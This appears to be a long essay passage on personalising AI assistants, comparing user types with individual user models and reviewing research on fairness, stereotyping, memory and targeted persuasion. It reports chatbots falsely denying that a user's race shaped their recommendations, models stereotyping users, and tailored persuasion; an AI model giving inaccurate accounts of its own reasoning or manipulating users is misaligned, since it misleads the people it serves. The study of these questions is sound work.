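Variational preference learning did no better than the single reward model, possibly because it had learned to ignore the user vectors, the failure Kim and Kim described. P-RLHF did much better, but still predicted the minority's choices less accurately than the majority's. Dong and colleagues' per-user results showed a similar gap.

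Zhao and colleagues' own method first trains a specialist model for each group, then trains one model to match each specialist's scores for the users in that specialist's group. It needs group labels only during training, so the finished assistant doesn't have to work out who belongs to the minority. The method helped the minority without hurting the majority on either dataset.

But the minority still did best with a model of its own, by 8 to 12 percentage points. That favours types if the system can find the group's members, but it offers little for someone like Iris, who has no group.

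### Grey sheep

Researchers who study recommender systems use the term "grey sheep" for users who only partly agree with every group of other users. *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations* (Gras, Brun and Boyer, 2017) studied them using 20 million film ratings, and counted the 6% of users with the most unusual ratings as grey sheep. These users had rated 103 films on average, so a lack of data wasn't the main problem.

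Matrix factorisation gives every user their own vector, yet its typical error was larger for grey sheep (1.18 stars) than for everyone else (0.78 stars). The method minimises the total error over all users, and grey sheep are too few to affect that total much.

Gras and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **A model trained only on grey sheep** was worse, with an error of 1.27.
- **Giving grey sheep more weight in training** didn't help. Equal weights worked best.
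- **A separate model for each grey sheep**, trained on that person's ratings and those of the 1,500 most similar normal users, reduced the error to 1.06 in a sample of 300.

The separate models improved predictions for 72% of the sample and gave a fifth of the sample a lower error than the typical normal user. For those who had gained little, Gras and colleagues tried up to 500 random sets of normal users, which raised the number of people they could help. With that many attempts, though, some sets will look good by luck. Gras and colleagues regard a separate model for each person as a proof of concept that is too expensive for a real service.

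Some of the remaining error may come from inconsistent ratings, which even a perfect model of someone's taste can't predict.

In *Fulfilling the Needs of Gray-Sheep Users*, Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett (2011) put users who weren't similar enough to any cluster into a separate one. They then stopped using other people's ratings to make predictions for these users, and instead built each one a model from the genres, directors, keywords and reviews of films that user had rated. This cut the error for these users by 5.4% on one film site and 11.4% on another. The first figure is based on only 18 people and is well within the margin of error, but the second is based on 157.

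*Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that music listeners with unusual tastes got less accurate recommendations overall, but one subgroup of them did better than mainstream listeners and another did worst of all. A single "unusual taste" type would have combined these two subgroups.

Badly served users may also leave. *Stay or Stray* (2026) models a platform with a majority and a niche group, and proves that the niche group disengages completely once the majority's share passes a threshold. Data from a real platform were consistent with the model. If an assistant loses its worst-served users this way, its average accuracy could rise because they no longer count toward it.

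Users who do fit a type could lose out too. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found that, in three standard datasets, data from very active users with niche tastes was especially useful for improving recommendations, including those for mainstream users.

### Treating similar people similarly

Types can also be unfair to people near a boundary, even if their tastes are quite ordinary. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a standard known as individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand get similar treatment. For any two people x and y,

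D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is how different the two people are, and M(x) is the set of x's probabilities of getting each possible treatment. D is how much two such sets differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose an assistant gives short answers to users below 0 on a scale from −5 to +5 and long answers to everyone else. Jonas is at −0.1 and Kira is at +0.1. If d is the gap between them divided by the length of the scale, then d is 0.02. But Jonas always gets short answers and Kira always gets long ones, so D is 1, fifty times the limit of 0.02. Any hard boundary on a continuous scale has this problem.

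Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertising network that sorted people into 66 segments. One, "White Picket Fences", contained people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a household income of around $50,000. A bank used the segments to choose which credit card to show each visitor. To meet the standard, the network would have to assign people to segments partly at random, with similar people having similar odds of being placed in each segment.

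Jonas could then have a 49% chance of long answers and Kira a 51% chance. But a lottery is a poor way to choose an assistant's style, since a user at +2 would get short answers 30% of the time. Soft membership or a user vector can give both of them almost the same medium-length answer. (Strictly, D could still be 1, because it treats answers of 300 and 301 words as completely different outcomes. Developers would need a measure of how much the answers themselves differ.)

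A defender of types can reply that people disagree about the right way to measure similarity. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks what it means to be similar, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that people who are similar for one purpose may not be for another. Two users might both write short messages, one because she is a busy expert and the other because typing hurts. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that, in many realistic settings, the right measure won't be a simple function of the features a system records.

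Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the measure is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and typically expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

The reply works for some boundaries. The law treats people differently once they turn 18, so a measure of similarity that jumps at that age is defensible, and a rule about adult content can follow it. But the reply doesn't work for "professionals" and "learners" if the only reason to think Jonas and Kira differ is that an algorithm put them in different groups.

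Individual fairness does little for Iris, however. Dwork and colleagues note that treating everybody identically always meets the standard. An assistant could therefore meet it by giving every user the average answer, and Iris's squared error would be 6.25.

### Simulated users are too alike

Developers often test personalisation on people simulated by language models. These tests can miss atypical users because the simulated population contains so few of them.

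*The Persona Fidelity Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured this using data from about 268,000 Amazon product reviewers. The researchers learned a vector for each person's preferences, then placed AI personas on the same scales by testing their reactions to selected products. Some personas were "grounded", meaning the language model had seen a real user's history.

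Within groups, the vectors for grounded personas were roughly 8 to 20 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.99), while those for matched real users were roughly 47 to 56 degrees apart (0.56 to 0.68). On a measure of how much of the real population had a persona nearby, the grounded personas scored only 4.6% to 9.4%.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem. The personas ranked items with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85, but a model can score well on such a test by knowing which products most people like. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found the same pattern in survey answers. Across 133 questions, the models' average predictions correlated at 0.77 with people's average answers, but the models were poor at predicting how an individual would differ from the average.

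Longer descriptions don't necessarily help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that richer personas made the models' behaviour less diverse, and that simulations of groups that strongly disagree in reality often gave similar answers.

Unusual combinations of views also seem to be too rare among simulated people. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared personas from 28 language models with respondents to a large American survey on 52 attitude questions. The personas' attitudes were much more closely correlated than real people's. People who hold a typical liberal view on one question and a typical conservative view on another are therefore probably more common in the real population than in the simulated one.

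Simulation can also exaggerate differences. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that models that followed their personas more faithfully tended to push people high and low on a trait towards opposite ends of the scale. Large gaps between groups and little variation within them favour types, much as the planted groups in earlier experiments did.

Blending reward models produces more varied simulated users than writing personas does. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 simulated users different weightings of ten reward models and let them choose among eight answers to each prompt. One answer won a majority for only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% when the researchers used 1,000 written personas. The researchers don't claim that their users closely resemble real people. The added variety may not match the ways real people differ, so a developer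 who wants to know how an assistant treats atypical people still has to recruit some.

### The right to be an exception

Even a well-tested system will be wrong about some people. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that people have a right not to have a decision-maker simply presume that a rule fits them. Their main examples are decisions about loans, jobs and bail. The argument runs roughly as follows:

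1. Developers train and evaluate data-driven rules on averages, so high accuracy doesn't show that a rule suits a particular person.
2. Every such rule has exceptions, and nobody can reliably identify them in advance.
3. One rule may decide many cases, so the same person can suffer the same mistake repeatedly. Human employers also misjudge applicants, but in different ways, so someone whom one employer rejects may impress another.
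4. Respect for people's dignity requires taking their particular circumstances seriously when a decision could seriously harm them.
5. A decision-maker should therefore impose a harmful outcome only after taking enough care, given the possible harm, to rule out that the person is an exception.

Cen and Raghavan compare this to a 1976 US Supreme Court ruling against mandatory death sentences. The Court required sentencers to consider each offender's character and record because the punishment was so serious and irrevocable.

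"The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule" proposes judging a decision by how individualised it is, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. Using more information about someone makes a decision more individualised, but it can also make the prediction less certain. If a medical system compares patients on age, height and weight, it may find thousands of similar cases. If it adds their weight in every year of their lives, it may find hardly any to base a prediction on.

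The right doesn't let people overturn any decision they dislike, and a system can respect it and still make mistakes. A coin toss violates it even if it happens to produce the correct prison sentence. Cen and Raghavan say that cursory consideration is enough when little is at stake. This is true of most decisions about an assistant's style, so giving Iris answers that are too short is bad service but hardly a violation of her rights. Decisions about medical advice, a possible crisis or access to information can be much more serious.

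### Would an "other" type be enough?

A system of types could add an "other" type for people who fit nowhere else, but treating everyone in that type alike can make predictions about them worse. If the type contained Iris at 2.5 and an equally extreme user at −2.5, its centre would be 0, and the squared error for Iris would rise from 2.90 to 6.25. Gras and colleagues' model trained only on grey sheep shows that this is a real risk.

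In Zhao and colleagues' PersonalLLM, the minority was also a collection of users with uncommon preferences, but extra training on their data raised accuracy by 16 points. Two differences may explain this. PersonalLLM's specialist model started from a model trained on everyone, while Gras and colleagues' model never saw normal users' ratings. Its simulated users were also blends of the same few reward models, so those with uncommon preferences may have had a lot in common.

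"Other" works better as a warning that the assistant shouldn't rely on types for this person. Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett used their extra cluster this way, switching its members to individual models. Individual models provide the individualisation Cen and Raghavan ask for, but the assistant would still have to consider how uncertain it is and what harm a mistake could do.

Falling back on generic behaviour is simpler, but that behaviour is designed for the average user, so Iris would again have an error of 6.25. The fallback makes more sense when it is unclear which type applies. If the system wrongly placed someone at −2.5 in the upper type, the error would be 10.9, and treating that person as average would reduce it to 6.25.

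When a mistake could do serious harm, the fallback should be the safest option, even if it isn't the most common one. ChatGPT's under-18 default follows this principle by accounting for both uncertainty and harm. But it leaves misclassified adults to prove their age, whereas Cen and Raghavan want the burden of proof to fall mainly on the decision-maker.

An assistant can sometimes protect users for whom the usual advice is wrong without identifying them. Advice to drink plenty of water suits most people in hot weather, but it can harm someone with heart or kidney failure whose doctor has told them to limit fluids. The assistant could ask about such conditions first, or mention the exception in its answer to everyone.

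## Stereotyping with types and with individual estimates

A type can predict someone's preferences correctly and still give that person reason to object. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) examines this complaint through a 1965 protest in Philadelphia. Managers at Dewey's, a lunch counter popular with young gay customers, told staff not to serve troublemakers, and staff took this to mean anyone who looked queer. The Janus Society, a gay rights group, handed out leaflets urging Dewey's to judge customers by how they behaved. Beeghly points out that this objection would hold even if queer customers had been rowdier on average.

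The same argument against types in an AI assistant goes like this:

1. Everyone has a moral claim to treatment as an individual.
2. Judging people by their group violates that claim.
3. An assistant that sorts users into types judges them by their group.
4. The assistant therefore wrongs its users, even if its generalisations are accurate.

### Is it wrong to judge people by their group?

Beeghly rejects the second premise. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket sees someone in a uniform and expects help. She is judging a stranger purely by group membership, but it is hard to believe she is doing anything wrong.

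The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Beeghly quotes, doubts that it is wrong to rely on sound generalisations that have exceptions. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes profiling as a universal feature of human thinking. Using evidence about an individual also requires generalising. If a user has asked for shorter answers five times, an assistant can expect a sixth request only because people's tastes usually persist. A user vector also depends on scales that the system learned from other people.

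This defeats the claim that all generalising is wrong, but some ways of generalising might still be wrong. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that we are treating someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us, including statistics. By this standard, an assistant that has seen fifty of a user's choices shouldn't keep giving them the average answer for their type. An assistant would also fail this standard if it ignored an informative group label, like the one in the earlier shrinkage example, which was worth about seven observations.

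Beeghly objects that the definition doesn't explain why people are owed more than objects, since someone who ignores relevant information about a cup hasn't wronged the cup. Beeghly also objects that the definition excuses some bigots. A man who grew up in an isolated sect might ride a bus past the Dewey's protest and think the protesters are degenerates. He would still meet the definition's standard if he had no reasonable access to better information.

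Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) bases the requirement on respect for autonomy. In a later version that Beeghly quotes, he sets two conditions. We must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how a person has shaped their own life, and we must not judge their choices in a way that belittles their capacity to choose. An assistant violates the first condition if it simplifies its physics explanations because a user is 80, even though she has mentioned her doctorate in physics. It doesn't violate either condition by predicting that she will probably want larger text.

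Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, reply that we can disregard someone's autonomy without disregarding their individuality. Wrongly locking someone up, for example, does the first but not obviously the second. They think we should instead recognise people as agents, and add that people sometimes act as part of a group. If a user is drafting a letter for a tenants' association, an assistant that tailors it to her personal tastes is wrongly treating her as if she were writing for herself.

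Beeghly doubts that any version can identify every case of wrongful stereotyping, because the bigot on the bus can pass Eidelson's test too. She concludes that "you didn't treat me as an individual" is sometimes a fair complaint, but that other wrongs, such as disrespect or harm, make it fair.

That seems right for assistants. The category alone is often harmless, as it was for the lost child. Ignoring evidence about the individual is a fault, but a small one if it only makes an answer 50 words too long. How the assistant uses the inference matters most. If it withholds an option or gives worse advice because of who it takes the user to be, the user has a serious complaint, whether the inference came from a type or a vector.

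### How people get beyond a category

In 1990 the psychologists Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg proposed that people's impressions of others lie on a continuum from category to individual. We place a stranger in a category, such as "nurse", almost at once. If the stranger doesn't matter to us, we stop there. Otherwise we look at further details, and if they fit the category, we keep it. If they don't, we try another category or a narrower one, such as "nurse who races motorbikes". We build an impression from the person's separate attributes only if that fails too.

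People pay more attention to someone's individual details when that person fits a type poorly. They also do so when they are motivated to, for example because they depend on the person for something they want or expect to have to justify their judgement.

A shrinkage estimate also moves from the group toward the individual, but it does so with every observation, whether or not the details fit the category. An assistant that has only a hard type for a user stops at the category. Software has no motivation of its own, so designers have to decide when the stakes justify looking more closely. Being open to correction isn't always enough, though. Beeghly notes that the staff at Dewey's might gladly have revised their opinion of a customer they got to know, but they would still have wronged that customer by turning them away.

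### Answers that change with the user's identity

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) used about 120,000 artificial requests to ask seven chatbots to recommend universities in the US or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, for example by adding "keep in mind, I am Black". Others hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, and the rest gave no clue. The researchers then looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place.

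Stating a race had the largest effect on recommendations, except for White users, for whom they hardly changed. Mentioning an organisation or interest associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect. Dialect had a minimal effect that was only occasionally significant.

The researchers also asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its recommendations. The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the chatbots recommended to Black users.

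| Model | Said race mattered | Said race didn't matter | User gave no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |

The denials were therefore unreliable, although the chatbots acknowledged the largest effects. But a changed recommendation doesn't prove that a chatbot inferred the user's race. Someone who mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities has also said something about what they value, and a human adviser might reasonably use that. The descriptions are harder to defend, because when only the dialect varied and every user had the same worry about cost, the chatbots emphasised part-time work more for Black users and lenient admissions more for Hispanic users.

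ChatGPT can remember users' names, and OpenAI studied the effect of those names in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). Six OpenAI models answered the same real requests as if they came from users with different names, such as Melissa and Anthony. Another language model compared the answers, and human raters checked a sample of its judgements.

The quality of the answers didn't differ significantly by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but were more common in open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. Across four models and tasks, the biases were 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. OpenAI included a test of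 this kind in its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6.

This is reassuring about names, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing a name doesn't capture differences in what people write about or how they write. Their automated judge also agreed with human raters less on race than on gender. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and found that these cues led to inconsistent conclusions. A developer who has tested only names therefore can't assume that an assistant's responses don't depend on its users' gender or race.

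### The types inside a language model

An assistant can respond to a user's group even if nobody has designed a type for it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for users' age, gender, education and social class inside a version of Llama 2. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that try to read an attribute from a model's internal state:

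probability that the user is in a group = sigmoid(sum over j of θ_j × x_j)

Here x_1 to x_5120 are the numbers that make up the network's state at one layer, and the θs are weights the researchers fitted to conversations with simulated users. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations held back from the fitting.

The researchers then changed the model's picture of the user by adding a multiple of a group's direction to the state:

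new state = old state + N × direction

The researchers asked 30 questions for each attribute and made the model answer each one twice, once for each of two contrasting groups. GPT-4 could tell which answer belonged to which group for 93% to 100% of the questions, so these directions affect what the model writes. In one case, the model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it said that no direct flights were available after the researchers moved its representation of the user towards low social class. This false statement helps nobody, including a budget traveller who might welcome cheaper options.

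Nineteen people then used a chatbot with a dashboard that showed these estimates and let users change them. After six messages, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over whole conversations, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Most participants were students or researchers, and 19 people are too few to establish how common such differences are. But the dashboard let participants find problems that the developers hadn't anticipated.

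The simulated users came from language models, which often convey a person's gender or class through stereotypes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated stated identity from stereotypes by using templates to write 14,000 conversations. The user either stated an identity or didn't, then mentioned six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, which were either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

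When users stated no identity, stereotypically Asian items raised the share of conversations in which a probe classified the user as Asian from 7.4% to 98.8% for Gemma 2, and from zero to 24.6% for Llama 3.1. Users would have had trouble finding this out, because when they asked directly about their own race, gender, age or class, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when one of these users asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

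Stating an identity helped but did not always prevent stereotyping. When users gave their gender and then mentioned interests stereotypical of another, the probes showed that Llama assigned them the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

### What memory adds

A stored user profile can affect a model's answers even when it is irrelevant to the question. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on emotional understanding, with questions such as how Kevin most likely feels when he gets an unexpected promotion. The questions are about other people, so the user's identity shouldn't matter, and the researchers removed nine questions where reviewers thought it might. They then added a user profile to the model's memory. Each of the 30 profiles had two versions, one describing a wealthy, well-connected user and the other a user with neither wealth nor good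 connections.

Adding a profile significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, usually lowering it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.1% with the advantaged profiles and 77.4% with the disadvantaged ones. Six models did significantly better with advantaged users, and one did better with disadvantaged users.

Claude's score differed by 2.7 points between rich and poor users, while giving it any user profile lowered its score by at least 10.8 points. The unequal treatment deserves attention, but the model's use of irrelevant information was the larger problem. A more detailed profile of each individual wouldn't fix that and might make it worse.

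These models are old, but newer work also suggests that assistants use memory too freely. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred answers that drew on their personal memories in 38.7% of comparisons, preferred answers without those memories in 41.9%, and rated the rest about equal. When the models were told to personalise more, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

### Can user vectors avoid stereotyping?

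A user vector can lead to stereotyping even if it has no entry for gender or ethnicity, because its other entries can carry that information. The internal state that Chen and colleagues examined was a list of continuous numbers, and they could infer users' groups from it with simple formulas. Training that selects the scales that best predict people's choices will tend to produce scales that correlate with gender if men and women in the data choose differently.

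Several weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose half of an assistant's users are women, and each of ten interests is 1.5 times as common among women as among men. One interest raises the probability that a user is a woman only from 50% to 60%. All ten raise it to 98%, because the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. This assumes that the interests are unrelated within each gender, which exaggerates the effect. Deleting the gender column from a database therefore doesn't remove the information about gender.

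In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this with real users. They added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to about 34,500 conversations between real people and chatbots. Three open models, including Qwen 3.6, answered the same questions after every conversation, so any difference in the answers came from what the person had discussed earlier.

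Where a model's recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. The salaries recommended in individual conversations could differ by $20,000. On the yes-or-no questions, at most two answers in 50 differed between groups.

The models also seemed poor at inferring users' attributes. Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, predicted seven attributes of PRISM participants from their conversations. It did better than always naming the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Probes of two smaller models did better than chance, but far worse than Chen and colleagues' probes did on simulated users. Tests that use simulated conversations therefore probably exaggerate how much a model can infer about a user from an ordinary chat.

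The topic of the earlier conversation affected the language model Gemma 3's salary recommendations more than the user's group did. The table shows the average difference between the salaries it recommended after two people's conversations.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added between $173 and $194, while changing the group added between $4 and $25. Most of the difference remained even when the topic and group were both the same, perhaps partly because the researchers sorted these conversations into only 22 broad topics.

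Topics can still create gaps between groups. Conversations about job searches led to lower recommended salaries, and younger users discuss job searches more often. Suppose such a conversation lowers the recommendation by $1,500, and 30% of younger users have had one, compared with 10% of older users. The average gap between the age groups is then 0.2 × $1,500, or $300, even though the model has no estimate of anyone's age. In the data, accounting for topics reduced the influence of demographic attributes by a median of about 15%, so topics explained only part of that influence.

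A model that responds to job searches affects young people much as stereotyping would, and the effect is harder to notice. Under a strict definition it isn't stereotyping them, because it doesn't ascribe anything to them as a group. The treatment is also unfair to the individual. In this study, conversations about planning a cheap holiday lowered the pay that the models recommended asking for, and nobody should be told to ask for less pay because they planned a cheap holiday. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with the political questions.

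Individual estimates can reduce stereotyping when they measure the relevant preference directly. Once an assistant has seen a user choose between detailed and simple explanations forty times, it has little reason to guess from their hobbies. After only two or three choices, or when the user raises an unfamiliar subject, the estimate still depends heavily on what similar people wanted. The user may also find an individual estimate harder to challenge than a named type.

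A model's written reasoning can reveal things that its final answer does not. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested how users' identities affect the code that models write, and found that references to nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in the final answers than in the reasoning before them.

### When an assistant should use a group

Some facts about a user's group determine the right answer. A driver who asks whether they may turn right at a red light needs a different answer in New York City than in most of the United States. The law applies to everybody who drives there, so the assistant doesn't have to predict anything about the driver's personality. Similarly, a person who reads only Portuguese needs an answer in Portuguese.

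An assistant can reasonably infer some things from a user's disability but not others. A deaf user who wants to complain to a bank probably needs an alternative to a phone number. But they may not use sign language, and an assistant that assumes they do is stereotyping.

Ignoring groups isn't neutral either. In Kantharuban and colleagues' tests, requests that gave no clue about race produced recommendations much like those for White users. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get an equally good match. A Black student who wants to consider historically Black universities may be worse off with a chatbot that treats everyone alike. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that racial inferences needn't be disrespectful and that respect can sometimes require them.

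Still, a user who mentions their race hasn't agreed to every generalisation about it. When users stated their race, the chatbots responded as if Asian students wanted science and engineering programmes and told Black students about agricultural ones. Llama 3.1 70B recommended such a narrow set of neighbourhoods to Black users that only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents lived in them, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

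### Types that users declare

A type that the user declares has clear advantages over one that the assistant infers. The user knows that the assistant has the information and usually knows what it is for. Users are also more likely to be right about their own gender or first language than a system that guesses from their hobbies.

Many facts in an assistant's memory fall in between, because users mention them for one purpose and the assistant keeps them for others. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their data. Based on a search for words such as "remember" and "save", users had explicitly requested only 4% of these memories, yet 84% were grounded directly in what users had told the chatbot. Of the 65 participants with saved memories, 54% had at least one containing data that European law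 treats as especially sensitive, most often about health. OpenAI's policy was not to save such information unless asked.

A woman who mentions her diabetes while planning a meal has shared it for that purpose. She may be glad if the assistant remembers it when she next asks for a recipe, but not if it affects the career advice she gets. An assistant could store the source and purpose of each fact, and ask before using a sensitive one for something else.

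When a user's stated identity conflicts with what an assistant infers, the assistant should usually go by what the user said. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández showed that this is technically possible. They pushed a model's internal state towards the user's stated identity, which largely overcame the effect of stereotypical interests. Stopping a model from guessing when the user had not stated an identity was much harder. Pushing the state towards "no information" often made the answers mention the stereotyped group more.

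Age is a reasonable exception. ChatGPT's age prediction can override the date of birth a user has given, because children have a motive to lie about their age and the safeguards exist to protect them. An assistant has no similar reason to override what an adult says about their gender or ethnicity based on a liking for sewing or miso soup.

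## Does a finer user model make manipulation easier?

An assistant that learns how to please a user also learns something about how to influence them. This suggests an argument against individual user models:

1. Different messages move different people.
2. The more exact a user model is, the better it predicts which message will move a given person.
3. A language model can write that message for each person at almost no cost.
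4. Individual user models therefore make manipulation easier than types do.

### Tailoring, persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is influencing a person by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it. Suppose Lena asks an assistant about mortgages, and the assistant's user model includes the facts that she likes short explanations, has an irregular income and decides badly under time pressure. The assistant could use this same model to tailor its answer, persuade her honestly or manipulate her. Keeping the explanation short is helpful tailoring. Pointing out that fixed payments can be risky on an irregular income is honest persuasion, because it gives her a reason that bears on the decision. Telling her that she must sign tonight, when she has weeks, is manipulation.

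It is harder to say whether matching messages to people's personalities is manipulative. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* calls the practice arguably manipulative when it happens without people's awareness or control. But an extravert who sees a party-themed ad for a phone may simply be learning about features they would enjoy.

Most experiments measure how much people are persuaded, but not whether the means were fair. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) is an exception, because it separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. The other experiments are mainly evidence about the power to influence people, which an honest persuader could use too.

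### How much a perfect model could add

A user model helps a persuader only if people respond differently to the same messages. Suppose a campaign has two ads that are equally persuasive on average, and the difference between their effects on a person follows a bell curve. Showing each person the ad that the user model favours adds

gain = 0.4 × ρ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of that difference across people, and ρ is the correlation between the predicted and true differences. If σ is 2 percentage points, a mediocre model (ρ = 0.3) adds 0.24 points and a perfect one adds 0.8. If everybody responds alike, σ is zero and even a perfect model adds nothing.

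A campaign with only two ads just needs to know which one works better on each person. A type that records this is as useful as a perfect user vector. Precision matters more when there are many messages to choose from, which is why language models have revived the worry about targeting.

### Ads matched to personality

The best-known evidence for the worry comes from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), which describes three field experiments that reached over 3.5 million people. Ads that matched people's extraversion or openness got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ads. These are relative increases, so if 10 people in 10,000 normally buy something, 50% more means 15.

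*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports studies in which language models wrote the messages. In one study, 471 people compared iPhone ads that GPT-3 had written for opposite personalities, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" and "reserved and quiet". People who were one standard deviation more extraverted rated the ad written for extraverts about 0.29 standard deviations higher. The effects were smaller for openness (0.16) and conscientiousness (0.20), and agreeableness had no effect.

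Participants in that study rated ads against each other, so the result shows that a matching ad appeals more than a mismatched one. It doesn't show that a matching ad beats a good generic one, or that the ads led anyone to buy a phone.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also found small but consistent effects for political ads in four studies. It estimates that matching ads to personality would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. It counts people as persuaded if they rate an ad's persuasiveness above the middle of a five-point scale, which is much easier to achieve than changing their vote.

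### One trait or several

Unlike these experiments, a 2023 study by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested whether a finer model works better than a coarse one (described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*). The researchers first showed more than 23,000 people different video ads about a US immigration bill or a universal basic income, and trained a model to predict which ad would work best on whom. They then tested the model's choices on over 5,000 more people.

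Choosing ads by a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. Using up to four traits added nothing. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign. The result suggests that types are enough for a persuader, though the choice was limited to existing ads.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) removed that limit in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4 wrote a new message for each participant, using one to nine facts about them, such as their age and political affiliation. Other participants got a message tailored to the wrong attributes, or an untailored message meant to be as good as possible. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved people, compared with a control group.

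| Issue | Tailored to the wrong attributes | Tailored correctly | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| All four | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 |

Overall, correctly tailored and untailored messages did not differ to a statistically significant degree, but on China and NATO the untailored message was significantly better. If an experiment had compared only the two tailored versions, targeting might have appeared to work on NATO. The pattern was similar for donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026). Wrongly personalised appeals consistently did worst, while correctly personalised ones beat generic ones in only one of the two studies.

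Messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. Each extra attribute added 0.13 points on average, which was not significant, but going from one attribute to nine could plausibly have changed the effect by anything from −0.6 to +2.7 points.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to almost everybody. They also suspect that GPT-4 misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced each group to its most common view and wrote messages that seemed stereotyped. If so, a persuader who knew a person's actual opinions might do better.

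*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* likewise found no clear advantage for microtargeting over one generic message.

### Debates and conversations

A conversation gives a persuader more chances to use information about the other person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 on topics such as school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

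When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who lacked them (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher than with that human opponent, which was not a significant difference. The personal data therefore increased GPT-4's odds by about half (1.812/1.219 = 1.49). This increase was only just significant (P = 0.04), and GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates with the data and 150 without it. The same data did not detectably help human debaters.

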